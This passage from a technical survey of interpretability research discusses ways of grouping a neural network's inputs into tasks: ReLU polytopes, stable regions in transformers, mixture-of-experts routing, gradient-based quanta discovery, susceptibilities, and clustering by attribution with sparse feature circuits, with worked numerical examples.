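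The same holds for deeper networks. For a fixed on/off pattern, every layer is linear, and a series of linear layers is linear too. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs with a given on/off pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents.

### The polytope account

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed these regions, called polytopes, as basic units for explaining networks, because the network applies one fixed linear formula within each. Researchers had mostly used single neurons or directions in activation space, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and scaling up an activation can change the network's prediction even though the direction stays the same.

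The distance between two polytopes is the number of units whose on/off state differs. Neighbouring polytopes differ in one unit, so their formulas should usually be similar. In the example, moving from code 11 to code 10 removes $2(x_1-x_2)$ and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

This distance weights every unit equally, regardless of its effect on the output, so it can be misleading. For example, the network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ outputs $x$ for every input, but positive inputs have the code 10 and negative inputs have the code 01, which are the maximum distance apart for two-unit codes.

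Black and colleagues clustered the codes of individual tokens in GPT-2 small's MLP layers. One cluster in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one in a later layer grouped different words for the patients in medical trials. These codes are only approximate, because GPT-2's activation function is a smooth relative of ReLU and creates no sharp borders. In an image classifier, they found slightly more borders per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was larger in later layers and absent from an untrained network. But when they scaled up activations until the predicted class changed, it often changed where there were few borders.

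The clusters had a more basic limitation. The 2022 paper already acknowledged that polytopes didn't yet explain a network in terms of features that can be understood independently. In a later list of project ideas from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Lee Sharkey called the use of clustering the account's main downfall, because the resulting explanations weren't "composable". Suppose a network handles 20 subjects in 10 languages and processes subject and language separately. Clustering could give 200 groups, one for each combination, when 30 parts, one for each subject and each language, would explain them all. Sharkey suggested splitting the codes themselves into parts that can combine.

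### Far more regions than tasks

A network with $N$ ReLU units has up to $2^N$ codes, so 300 units would allow about $10^{90}$. The actual number is smaller because some codes are impossible (three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, not eight), but Black and colleagues note that it still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In a large network, two IOI sentences with different names would almost certainly have different codes. If we treated each region as a task, nearly every input would have its own task, and we would learn nothing about how the network generalises.

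The regions can also be too coarse. A linear network that copies $x_1$ to one output and $x_2$ to another has only one region, even though the two outputs are unrelated.

Transformers may have much larger regions in which the output barely changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for these plateaus in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produced at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt again with $A+\alpha(B-A)$ in place of $A$, moving $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final activation had moved:

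$$d(\alpha)=\lVert F(A)-F(A+\alpha(B-A))\rVert,$$

where $F$ is the rest of the model's computation on that prompt. If the output changed steadily, $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ would rise in a straight line. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "was in", it stayed almost flat, jumped, and then stayed almost flat again. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and models with random weights showed almost none.

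During a typical move between two prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the output jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer (the nearest equivalent to ReLU units) changed sign. A plateau therefore seems to contain many polytopes, though Janiak and colleagues call their evidence about size indirect. They report similar results for several other model families, but not for Gemma.

Plateaus are a more plausible size for tasks, but these probably reflect words more than tasks. The pairs with the gentlest change consistently ended in the same token, even when they had little else in common, and the pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. This isn't surprising after a single layer, because the activation at the last position probably still mostly describes the last token. Jumps also appeared after the seventh layer, but they were smoother.

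A plateau also groups activations by the output they lead to, which is a poor guide to the mechanism that produced it. If the correct name is "Mary" in one IOI sentence and "Kelly" in another, the model should give very different outputs even if it finds both names the same way.

### How a router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If $x$ is the token's activation vector and $W$ the router's weight matrix, the routing probabilities and the layer's output are

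$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx),\qquad y=\sum_{i\in T}p_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i$ is expert $i$ and $T$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities. With four experts, router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k=2$, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The output is $0.64E_1(x)+0.24E_2(x)$, and the other two experts don't run at all. (Some models rescale the chosen weights so that they sum to one.)

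Each token belongs to several groups at once, one for every expert that processes it, and to new groups at every layer. Grouping tokens by their full set of experts would have the same problem as polytopes, since there are over a trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 128.

Left to itself, training tends to produce a router that uses a few experts and neglects the rest. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing term to the loss,

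$$L_{\mathrm{balance}}=n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_iP_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ its average routing probability. Suppose that each token goes to one of four experts, and that 70% of tokens need one kind of computation while three other kinds make up 10% each. If the router gave each kind its own expert with full confidence, the term would be $4(0.49+0.01+0.01+0.01)=2.08$. Sending a quarter of the tokens to each expert would score only 1. So the term pushes the router to split the common kind between experts, even though the tokens all need the same thing.

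*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) shows that this pressure can make the router ignore whatever the tokens have in common. In the paper's simplified model, every token's vector is $\mu+\xi$, where $\mu$ is common to all the tokens and $\xi$ is particular to one. To spread the tokens evenly, the router has to give $\mu$ about the same score for every expert, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change which experts are chosen. If a training batch contains only a few documents, what the router ignores could include their subject.

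### What experts specialise in

Recent studies disagree about what experts specialise in, partly because they measure different things. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters, about a billion of them active for each token, and clustered tokens by their routing probabilities. The clusters followed word types such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names, so the tokens of a single document were spread across many clusters.

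*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow operations. The researchers gave a language model the 20 texts where an expert had the largest effect and asked it for a one-sentence label. Another language model then used the label to distinguish texts that activated the expert from texts that activated other experts. In selected layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most labels had an F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. For example, one expert in OLMoE's last layer promotes closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

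They also wrote new sentences to test the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, 80% of the time the router didn't select it. However, they measured contribution with an attribution score and didn't remove the experts to see whether the predictions changed.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, came to nearly the opposite view. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs activations from a few active features, to find, for each expert, the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. The average was 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE.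 An expert with a single narrow subject would score 1, and random features would score about 16.6. So an expert seems to serve many loosely related or unrelated purposes, though not a random collection. But a broad subject such as medicine could span several clusters, so a score of 1 is too strict a standard for a subject specialist.

The two results are compatible. An expert can have one prominent use, which would account for most of the texts where the expert has its largest effects, and many weaker uses that help predict when the router selects it. Lasy and colleagues suggest that sharing an expert between unrelated subjects causes less interference because the subjects rarely occur together. They also suggest load balancing as a cause, because when a batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each one over many experts.

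Differences between subjects are easier to see inside the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron in six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the expert's routing weight, and kept the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind, such as two medical texts or two pieces of code, shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% for random selection. Part of the overlap within a subject comes from using the same experts, but the overlap was still 22 to 40 percentage points higher than expected from the number of neurons selected in each expert. Format also mattered, as multiple-choice and free-text versions of similar material shared only about 35% of their selected neurons, averaged over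 several selection rates.

The result shows that an expert is probably too large a unit, because two tokens can go to the same expert and depend mostly on different neurons there. It doesn't show that the network itself distinguishes these kinds of text, since the researchers chose the categories.

Routing may also add little to what the activations already show. The router is a linear function of the activation vector, so two tokens with very similar vectors must get similar scores, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out, but very different vectors can get similar scores too. They then ran solutions to 30 competition maths problems, written by 60 models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different writers shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as one writer's solutions to different problems. The routing therefore depended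 at least as much on how a solution was written as on which problem it solved, although a person would use the problem to define the task. This makes some sense for a network trained to predict the next word.

### Training experts to work together, and removing them

Wang, Bhagia and Min also trained a model, EMO, whose experts form more coherent groups. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages. It can then send the document's tokens only to experts in this pool, which can differ between documents. The size $d$ varies at random between documents, so the model learns to work with pools of any size. Load balancing within a few documents would work against this restriction, so the researchers balanced the experts over a much larger set of documents. The clusters of tokens then corresponded to subjects such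 as health and US politics, though nobody had labelled the documents by subject.

They tested both models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on a harder version of it. For each subject area, they used a few sample questions to choose the most relevant experts and removed the others. With a quarter of the experts left, the standard model lost over 10 percentage points and EMO lost about 1. With an eighth left, the standard model lost about 15 points and EMO about 3. With all their experts, the standard model scored 42.4% on MMLU and EMO scored 42.8%.

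The standard model's experts may still have coherent roles despite its losses. If some of them specialise in prepositions, text on every subject will use them, and no small set will be enough for biology. The test measures whether the experts are organised by subjects the researchers chose. EMO's success is good evidence that a small set of experts can be enough for a subject, but not that other subjects can do without those experts. Its training procedure also required each document to stay together, so its success can't show how a network would group its inputs without that constraint.

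The effect of removing experts can also depend on which tokens one tests. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of gpt-oss-20b's last two layers, choosing them by their use on one handwritten paragraph. On prompts about four different topics, the loss rose by less than 10%. It rose much more when the text included the model's answers, so testing only the prompts would have made the other 20 experts in each layer seem nearly useless.

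The network already computes on/off codes and expert choices, so they group inputs exactly with no extra computation. They are also facts about the network's computation, unlike a category such as IOI. But neither is evidence that the inputs in a group share a mechanism. An expert can do different things for different tokens, and two experts can learn the same thing, especially if load balancing has split a common kind of token between them. The usual mixture-of-experts design also doesn't split attention into experts, so every token goes through the same heads. In GPT-2 small, the known differences between ABBA and BABA sentences are in the signals between heads. If a mixture-of-experts model handled these sentences as GPT-2 small does, its routing could be the same for both.

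## Grouping inputs by gradients and by the response of the loss

Unlike expert routing, the gradient of the loss covers every weight in a network, including those in the attention heads, so it might differ between ABBA and BABA sentences. Michaud and colleagues used gradients to group tokens of ordinary text without choosing the groups beforehand. They were testing a theory of why language models improve as they grow, under which each group should contain the tokens that need the same skill.

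### From discrete skills to a smooth scaling law

When developers give a language model more weights, its average loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, called a scaling law. If $N$ is the number of weights and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain in a model of unlimited size, then

$$L(N)-L_\infty\propto N^{-\alpha}.$$

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.083 across six Pythia models. A seventh, the largest, didn't fit the curve. Particular abilities often improve less smoothly and appear quite suddenly at some model size.

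The quantization model is meant to account for both facts. It assumes that predicting text requires a long list of quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks, and that networks learn the most useful ones first. It also assumes that the frequencies of the quanta follow a power law, so that text calls for a few of them constantly and for a great many of them rarely. If we rank the quanta by frequency, the share of tokens that need the $k$-th is

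$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose that each token needs exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is $b$ before the network learns that quantum and $a$ afterwards. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\;\approx\;a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

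The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. If every quantum uses the same number of weights, $n$ is proportional to $N$, and the loss above $a$ falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. The curve looks smooth because it averages over very many small jumps. With an exponent of 0.083, halving the loss above $a$ would take about 4,200 times as many weights.

The same reasoning gives a scaling law for data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the number of quanta it can learn from $D$ examples grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, so the loss should fall as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

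A power law in the loss is weak evidence for quanta, because several other theories predict one without assuming discrete skills. Even in multitask sparse parity, where the subtasks are separate by design, the quanta theory was only roughly right. For one set of subtask frequencies, it predicted that the loss would fall as a power of training time with an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. The rarer subtasks took less time to learn than their frequencies implied.

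### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

To look for quanta in a language model, Michaud and colleagues developed a method called Quanta Discovery from Gradients, or QDG. They took 10,000 tokens from the test set of the Pile, the large collection of text used to train the Pythia models. They chose only tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 (a probability above about 90%), because a model that gets a token wrong has no mechanism for getting it right, and because they thought easy tokens were more likely to depend on a single quantum. They left out tokens that completed a repeat of an earlier three-token sequence, because these were very common and had clustered badly in early experiments.

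For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss in the smallest Pythia model then available. The model has about 19 million weights, not counting those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. They left these weights out of the gradient because such weights may reflect the words more than the computation in between. They then divided each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counted, and calculated the angular similarity $1-\theta/\pi$ for every pair of tokens, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients.

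The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the tokens as nodes and the similarities as the strengths of the links between them. It searches for groups whose tokens have strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. Checking every possible grouping would take too long, so the algorithm computes an approximate grouping from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities. The researcher has to specify the number of groups.

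A network with only three weights is small enough to work through by hand. In examples 1 and 2, the next token continues a sequence of numbers. In examples 3 and 4, it is the comma after an opening phrase such as "One day". These gradients are invented:

| Example | Gradient | Divided by its length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 3, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 3, 4) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
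| 4 | (0, 0, 0.1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The cosine of the angle between the first two is $0.6\times0.8+0.8\times0.6=0.96$. The angle is therefore 16.3 degrees, and the similarity is $1-16.3/180=0.91$. The other pairs work the same way:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| **2** | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| **3** | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| **4** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

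There are three ways to split four examples into two pairs. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 cuts links with a total strength of 0.66 + 0.50 + 0.62 + 0.50 = 2.28. The other two splits cut 2.83 and 2.87. The first split cuts the least, so the numbers form one pair and the commas form the other.

Even this small matrix shows some of the method's quirks. Examples 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.66 only because both gradients involve the second weight, which nearly all text might rely on. Example 4 counts as much as the others, although its gradient is so small that it might be mostly noise. And if we asked for three groups, the method would split the pair of commas because they are less similar than the other pair, although the network would be the same.

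With 400 groups, many but not all of the real clusters made sense. Most clusters contained only one distinct token, usually predicted for a consistent reason, but one contained many different numbers, each the next item in a numerical sequence. Michaud and colleagues also applied QDG to TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories. There, one cluster consisted of commas after phrases such as "A few moments later". Another seems to involve choosing the right noun from those already mentioned in the story. Of these clusters, this one is the closest to IOI, and it looks like a broader task that IOI might belong to.

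### What the clusters can miss

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it is "likely unrealistic" to assume that a single quantum predicts each token. If a token needs two quanta, its gradient probably has something in common with the gradients in both quanta's groups, but the algorithm must put the token in one of those groups or create a separate group for the combination.

The amount of computation is another problem. Ten thousand gradients with 19 million entries each come to 190 billion numbers, and there are about 50 million pairs to compare. This took a few hours on one graphics processor, but twice as many tokens would mean four times as many pairs. Dividing 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters also leaves only 25 tokens per cluster on average, so a skill that is rarely needed to predict text would hardly show up.

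Choosing tokens that the model predicts well also makes the gradients small. If the model gives the right token a probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is $p-1$, and the derivative for every other token is that token's own probability. All of these approach zero as $p$ approaches one. Dividing the gradient by its length corrects for its small size, but its direction then depends on which wrong tokens get the remaining probability. The model could predict two numbers using the same counting mechanism and still have different gradients, because the second most likely token was a comma in one text and "and" in the other.

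Including less certain tokens would strengthen the gradients but make them depend more on which of several plausible words happened to come next, as in the coin example. A 90% threshold would also probably exclude most IOI sentences from the clustering, because GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%.

### Cluster sizes and the predicted power law

If each cluster is a quantum, cluster sizes should follow the same power law as the frequencies of the quanta. A log-log plot of cluster size against rank should then be a line with a slope of −(1 + α) = −1.08, where α is the scaling exponent. Michaud and colleagues drew these curves for many numbers of clusters and measured a slope of about −1.24 along their outer edge between ranks 100 and 1,000.

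"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" puts the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction of −1.08, but also with many others. A test on multitask sparse parity gives more reason for doubt. Examples of the same subtask did have more similar gradients on average, but QDG gave a slope of about −1.1 when the correct value was −1.4. That error of 0.3 on a problem with a known answer is larger than the 0.16 gap between the measured and predicted slopes in the language model. If QDG also made the slope too shallow in the language model, the true slope would be even further from −1.08.

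The choice of tokens also limits the comparison. The theory concerns how often each quantum is needed across all text, but the clusters exclude the repeated sequences and contain only tokens that a very small model already predicts with confidence. I therefore put little weight on the agreement.

### Skills that compete and skills that build on each other

The original theory treats quanta as independent, so frequency alone decides the order in which a network learns them. *Physics of Skill Learning* keeps the power-law frequencies but lets skills compete. In one experiment, a small network learned two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network made little progress on the rarer task until it had finished the frequent one, then learned it quickly. Learning both took about twice as long as learning the frequent task, rather than the roughly ten times expected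 if the tasks were independent.

The paper's explanation is that tasks share a limited capacity for change. If $u_i$ is the part of skill $i$ that the network still lacks and $p_i$ is the skill's frequency, then

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_iu_i}{\sum_jp_ju_j+N_0},$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $N_0$ stands for wasted capacity. Suppose that $N_0$ is close to zero and two tasks have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1. At first the rarer task gets a tenth of the capacity, but once the network has learned the other, it gets nearly all of it. This might also explain why the rare subtasks in Michaud and colleagues' experiment took less time than expected. The effect depends on the training algorithm, and plain gradient descent doesn't produce it. In this model a skill can also be partly learned, so the discrete quanta are gone.

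When losses fall is therefore poor evidence for grouping inputs. If the loss on one kind of input levels off just as the loss on another starts to fall, the second skill may build on the first, or the two may be unrelated except that they competed.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, keep the discrete quanta but let them build on each other. A network that has to compute $x^8$ may find it easier to learn squaring first and apply it three times. They therefore rank each missing quantum $q$ by

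$$\omega_q=\frac{p_q}{\kappa_q},$$

where $p_q$ is the share of inputs that need it and $\kappa_q$ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already has. Some quanta are also prerequisites for others. A single input can need several quanta, so the groups overlap.

They tested this on a version of sparse parity in which some answers combine two parities with NAND, an operation that gives 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Each of 32 tasks had its own parity and one that it shared with other tasks. On the task they highlight, the loss first fell to about half a bit and stayed there, as expected of a network that has learned only the task's own parity. When that parity is 0, the answer must be 1, but when it is 1, the answer depends on the shared parity, so the network can do no better than chance and its loss is one bit, which makes the average half a bit. The loss dropped again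 once the network had learned the shared parity.

In another experiment, which matters more for task decomposition, they changed only how often the simpler tasks appeared relative to the composite tasks built from them. When the two were about equally common, the network learned the simpler tasks first. When the composite tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them first, which suggests that it had found direct solutions. So a network's own tasks may depend on the mix of its training data. If so, someone who knew only the rules behind the data couldn't work them out.

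Minniti and colleagues also trained a transformer to turn numerals into English number names, and recovered candidate quanta from copies of the model saved during training. A model built from these quanta reproduced much of the transformer's behaviour. But number naming is a small, regular problem, and a language model would be much harder to decompose into quanta.

### How the loss responds near the trained weights

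A gradient describes a network at one setting of its weights. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample many settings close to the trained one and look at which losses rise and fall together. From this they calculate susceptibilities, which estimate how a component would respond if some kind of text became slightly more common in the data.

They use a probability distribution over weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$:

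$$p(w)\propto\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The first term favours weights with a low overall loss $L$, and the second keeps them close to $w^*$. The constants $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strengths of the first and second terms, respectively. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, let $\phi_C$ be the rise in overall loss when only that component's weights move away from their trained values.

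Now suppose that a small share $h$ of the data is replaced with other text, which changes the loss from $L$ to $L+h\,\Delta L$. The distribution shifts slightly, and so does the average of $\phi_C$. With angle brackets for averages over the distribution, the susceptibility is

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\frac{d\langle\phi_C\rangle}{dh}\Big|_{h=0}=-\big(\langle\phi_C\,\Delta L\rangle-\langle\phi_C\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big).$$

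The second equality comes from differentiating the exponential. The right-hand side is minus the covariance of $\phi_C$ and $\Delta L$. All its averages are over the original distribution, so researchers don't have to change the data or retrain the network. For a single token, $\Delta L$ is the loss on that token minus the overall loss.

The weights are sampled with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. The noise keeps the weights moving, while the gradient and the pull towards $w^*$ keep them from drifting to values at which the network performs badly.

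A simplified example has three samples in which only one head's weights have moved:

| Sample | Rise in overall loss | Loss on token A | Loss on token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The covariance with the rise in overall loss is 0.027 for token A and −0.007 for token B. Reversing the signs gives −0.027 and 0.007, apart from a term that is the same for every token and disappears when researchers subtract the average. Damage to this head makes A less likely and B more likely, so the head probably helps to predict A and works against B. Baker and colleagues call these two roles expression and suppression. They found no simple relation between suppression in this sense and a component's direct effect on the logits, so this kind of suppression may differ from what head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small.

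Repeating this for every component gives each token a list of numbers that one can compare with other tokens' lists. Baker and colleagues tried it on a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers. The main directions of variation separated the heads that continue repeated patterns from heads that predict common short phrases. The numbers correlated very little with the loss on each token or with the effect of ablating a head, so they contain information that an ablation profile would miss. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped tokens by the 16 numbers from the same kind of small model, and coloured them by categories that the researchers supplied, such as word beginnings, spaces and repeated sequences.

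### The 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for groups without such categories. They calculated 32 susceptibilities in Pythia-14M for each of 780,000 tokens from 13 parts of the Pile, including code, legal opinions, emails and maths problems. They then removed the variation common to all tokens and linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours.

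Their clustering algorithm starts from a random token and follows the links to find a set with low conductance, which is the share of the set's link strength that leads out of it. A set of tokens linked only to each other would have a conductance of 0. If the search finds only a dense mass with no clear edge, the algorithm discards that region and starts again elsewhere. It also rejects sets of fewer than 20 tokens. The user therefore doesn't have to fix the number of clusters in advance, though it still depends on settings such as the number of neighbours.

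Many of the 510 resulting clusters distinguish different uses of the same token. Asterisks that mean multiplication are in a different cluster from those that mark italics, and opening quotation marks are in a different cluster from closing ones. Other clusters combine different tokens with the same role, such as "thus", "therefore" and "hence", or the names of variables after a multiplication sign. Some just contain tokens that complete a fixed phrase, such as "States" after "United".

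The clusters average 976 tokens each, so together they cover at most about 498,000 of the 780,000 tokens, and more than a third of the tokens belong to no cluster. These may be the tokens that depend on several patterns at once. Gordon and colleagues show mathematically that a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the network's responses to many patterns in the data, and that a tight cluster should form where one pattern dominates. The distinction between tokens dominated by one pattern and tokens that depend on several is much like the one between monogenic and polygenic tokens.

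### How far the checks support the clusters

A language model labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. For 12 clusters, they also judged whether 30 random examples from each fit its label. More than 90% of the examples fit in seven clusters, and fewer than 75% fit in only one. Most of the 12 clusters were chosen as illustrations, but the ones picked at random were all among the seven.

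Sparse autoencoder features provided an independent comparison. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of a sample of the cluster's tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Nearly all the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so they didn't match just by responding to everything.

This support is weaker than it may seem, partly because the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, as none were available for Pythia-14M. The features were also measured at the position of the token, after the model had read it, whereas susceptibilities concern how the model predicts the token beforehand. A feature that only recognises the word "States" would therefore match the "United States" cluster whatever mechanism had predicted the word. The missing half is not strong evidence against the clusters either, because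 several features can be active on one token, while the clustering can put it in only one group.

More convincing evidence comes from a control experiment in which Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis with plain Gaussian noise added to the trained weights, so that the samples no longer favoured weights with a low loss. They found 288 clusters instead of 510. The clusters were smaller and contained less varied tokens, and they no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. Much of the structure therefore depends on the shape of the loss around the trained weights, although the number of clusters doesn't by itself measure quality.

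The clusters also held together to some degree in five larger Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, where their conductance was well below 1, the value for random sets of tokens. But clustering the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because sampling is harder in a larger model or because larger models respond to more patterns at once. If the same groups appear in every model, they may reflect the structure of the Pile, the text all the models learned from, more than the computation of any one network.

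### One gradient or many samples

Sampling nearby weights can detect relationships between inputs that gradients and second derivatives at the trained weights miss. Suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, both zero after training. The loss is $u^4$ on inputs A and B, and $v^4$ on input C. All three gradients are zero, so QDG has no directions to compare, and the second derivatives are zero too. But when the weights move, the losses on A and B always rise together, while the loss on C varies separately. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) works out another small case in which susceptibilities detect an error that the second derivatives miss. Sampling should also help with tokens that a language model already predicts almost perfectly, since their losses can rise once the weights have moved.

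*The Loss Kernel* (2025) makes the connection with gradients easier to see. It measures the similarity of two inputs $z$ and $z'$ directly, as the covariance of their losses over sampled weights. If the samples stay very close to the trained weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of their movements, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_z,\ell_{z'})\approx g_z^\top\,\Sigma\,g_{z'},$$

where $g_z$ and $g_{z'}$ are the gradients. If all weights move equally and independently, this is the product of the gradients that QDG uses, apart from a constant. But when the samples favour a low loss, weights that would do a lot of damage move less, and so count for less.

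For example, suppose two inputs have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.98, so QDG would treat the inputs as nearly identical. Now suppose almost all text relies on the first weight, so its movements have a variance of only 0.01, while those of the second have a variance of 1. The covariance of the losses is then $10\times10\times0.01-1\times1=0$, and the inputs look unrelated. Comparing inputs by this covariance would therefore reduce the influence of components that everything uses.

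Gradients keep far more detail, however. QDG compares directions with 19 million entries, while Gordon and colleagues use 32 numbers for each token. If two inputs use the same heads with different signals, as ABBA and BABA sentences do in GPT-2 small, one number per head could easily miss the difference. Dividing the network into smaller components would help but require more sampling, and the calculation for Pythia-14M already used 16 graphics processors for up to five days.

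Susceptibilities also have the coin problem, because they too depend on the token that actually came next. In Pythia-14M, they form separate clusters for capitalised words after a full stop and for line breaks after a full stop. Where either could follow, the model does the same computation whichever comes next, but the cluster depends on which one the writer used.

A susceptibility is a prediction of the response to changed data, but it can be calculated without changing the data. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't test whether the response is reproducible when training continues. One could test this by training several copies of Pythia-14M a little further with more text from one cluster and checking whether the same components change each time.

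## Grouping inputs by the components that cause the output

Attribution scores are closer than gradients to what researchers mean by a circuit because they concern the network's actual output rather than how its weights should change. Circuit discovery already computes these scores for every example, but averages them over a dataset that someone chose. To group inputs by attribution, researchers postpone the averaging until they have clustered examples with similar scores. They then find a circuit for each cluster.

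### Circuits for clusters of ordinary text

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a nearly automatic pipeline that clusters text and finds a circuit for each cluster. They worked with the small language model Pythia-70M and used sparse autoencoder features as components. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x=\sum_i f_i v_i+b+\varepsilon,$$

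where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is (zero for most features), $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This last part accounted for 1–15% of the variance. They treated it as a component too, so a circuit can include parts that nobody can interpret.

Unlike an IOI sentence, a passage of ordinary text has no matching reference sentence, so Marks and colleagues used zero as each feature's reference value. If $m$ is the loss on the actual next token, switching off feature $i$ changes $m$ by about $-f_i\,\partial m/\partial f_i$. As in EAP-IG, they combined derivatives at several points (ten here), because a single derivative can underestimate effects in the earliest layers.

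For the clustering, they chose passages from the Pile much as Michaud and colleagues had, keeping confident predictions (a loss below 0.1 or 0.3) and leaving out repeats of earlier text. They tried several ways of describing each passage: the model's activations, the autoencoder features' activations, the estimated effects of components or features on the loss, and the weight gradients that Michaud and colleagues had used.

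They applied spectral clustering to 8,192 passages for every description except the gradients. They chose the number of clusters that produced the most clusters with more than one passage. Under this rule, a cluster of two passages counts as much as a cluster of two hundred, so the rule favours many small clusters. They compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers by random projection, which let them cluster 100,000 passages with a faster algorithm.

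To find the circuit for a cluster, Marks and colleagues added up each feature's effects over all positions in a passage, averaged the totals over the cluster, and kept the features and connections above a threshold. This gave thousands of circuits, but they measured faithfulness only on subject-verb agreement, a task they had chosen themselves. The circuits for two kinds of sentence, one with a relative clause between subject and verb and the other with a prepositional phrase there, shared over 85% of their features, so the model seems to treat the two constructions as nearly one task. The researchers inspected the clusters' examples and circuits by hand, and they call evaluation an important open problem.

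The inspection showed that a cluster can still contain several mechanisms. In one cluster, the next token was always "to" before a verb. The model predicted it using one mechanism for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another for objects that can come before it, as in "They asked us to". Both affected the output without fully joining. In another cluster, the model continued numbered sequences using both general features for "the next item" and narrow features that recognised a particular repeated number. Clustering had grouped the passages roughly by what the model predicted, and the circuits had then merged the mechanisms within each group.

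### DCD-Cluster, step by step

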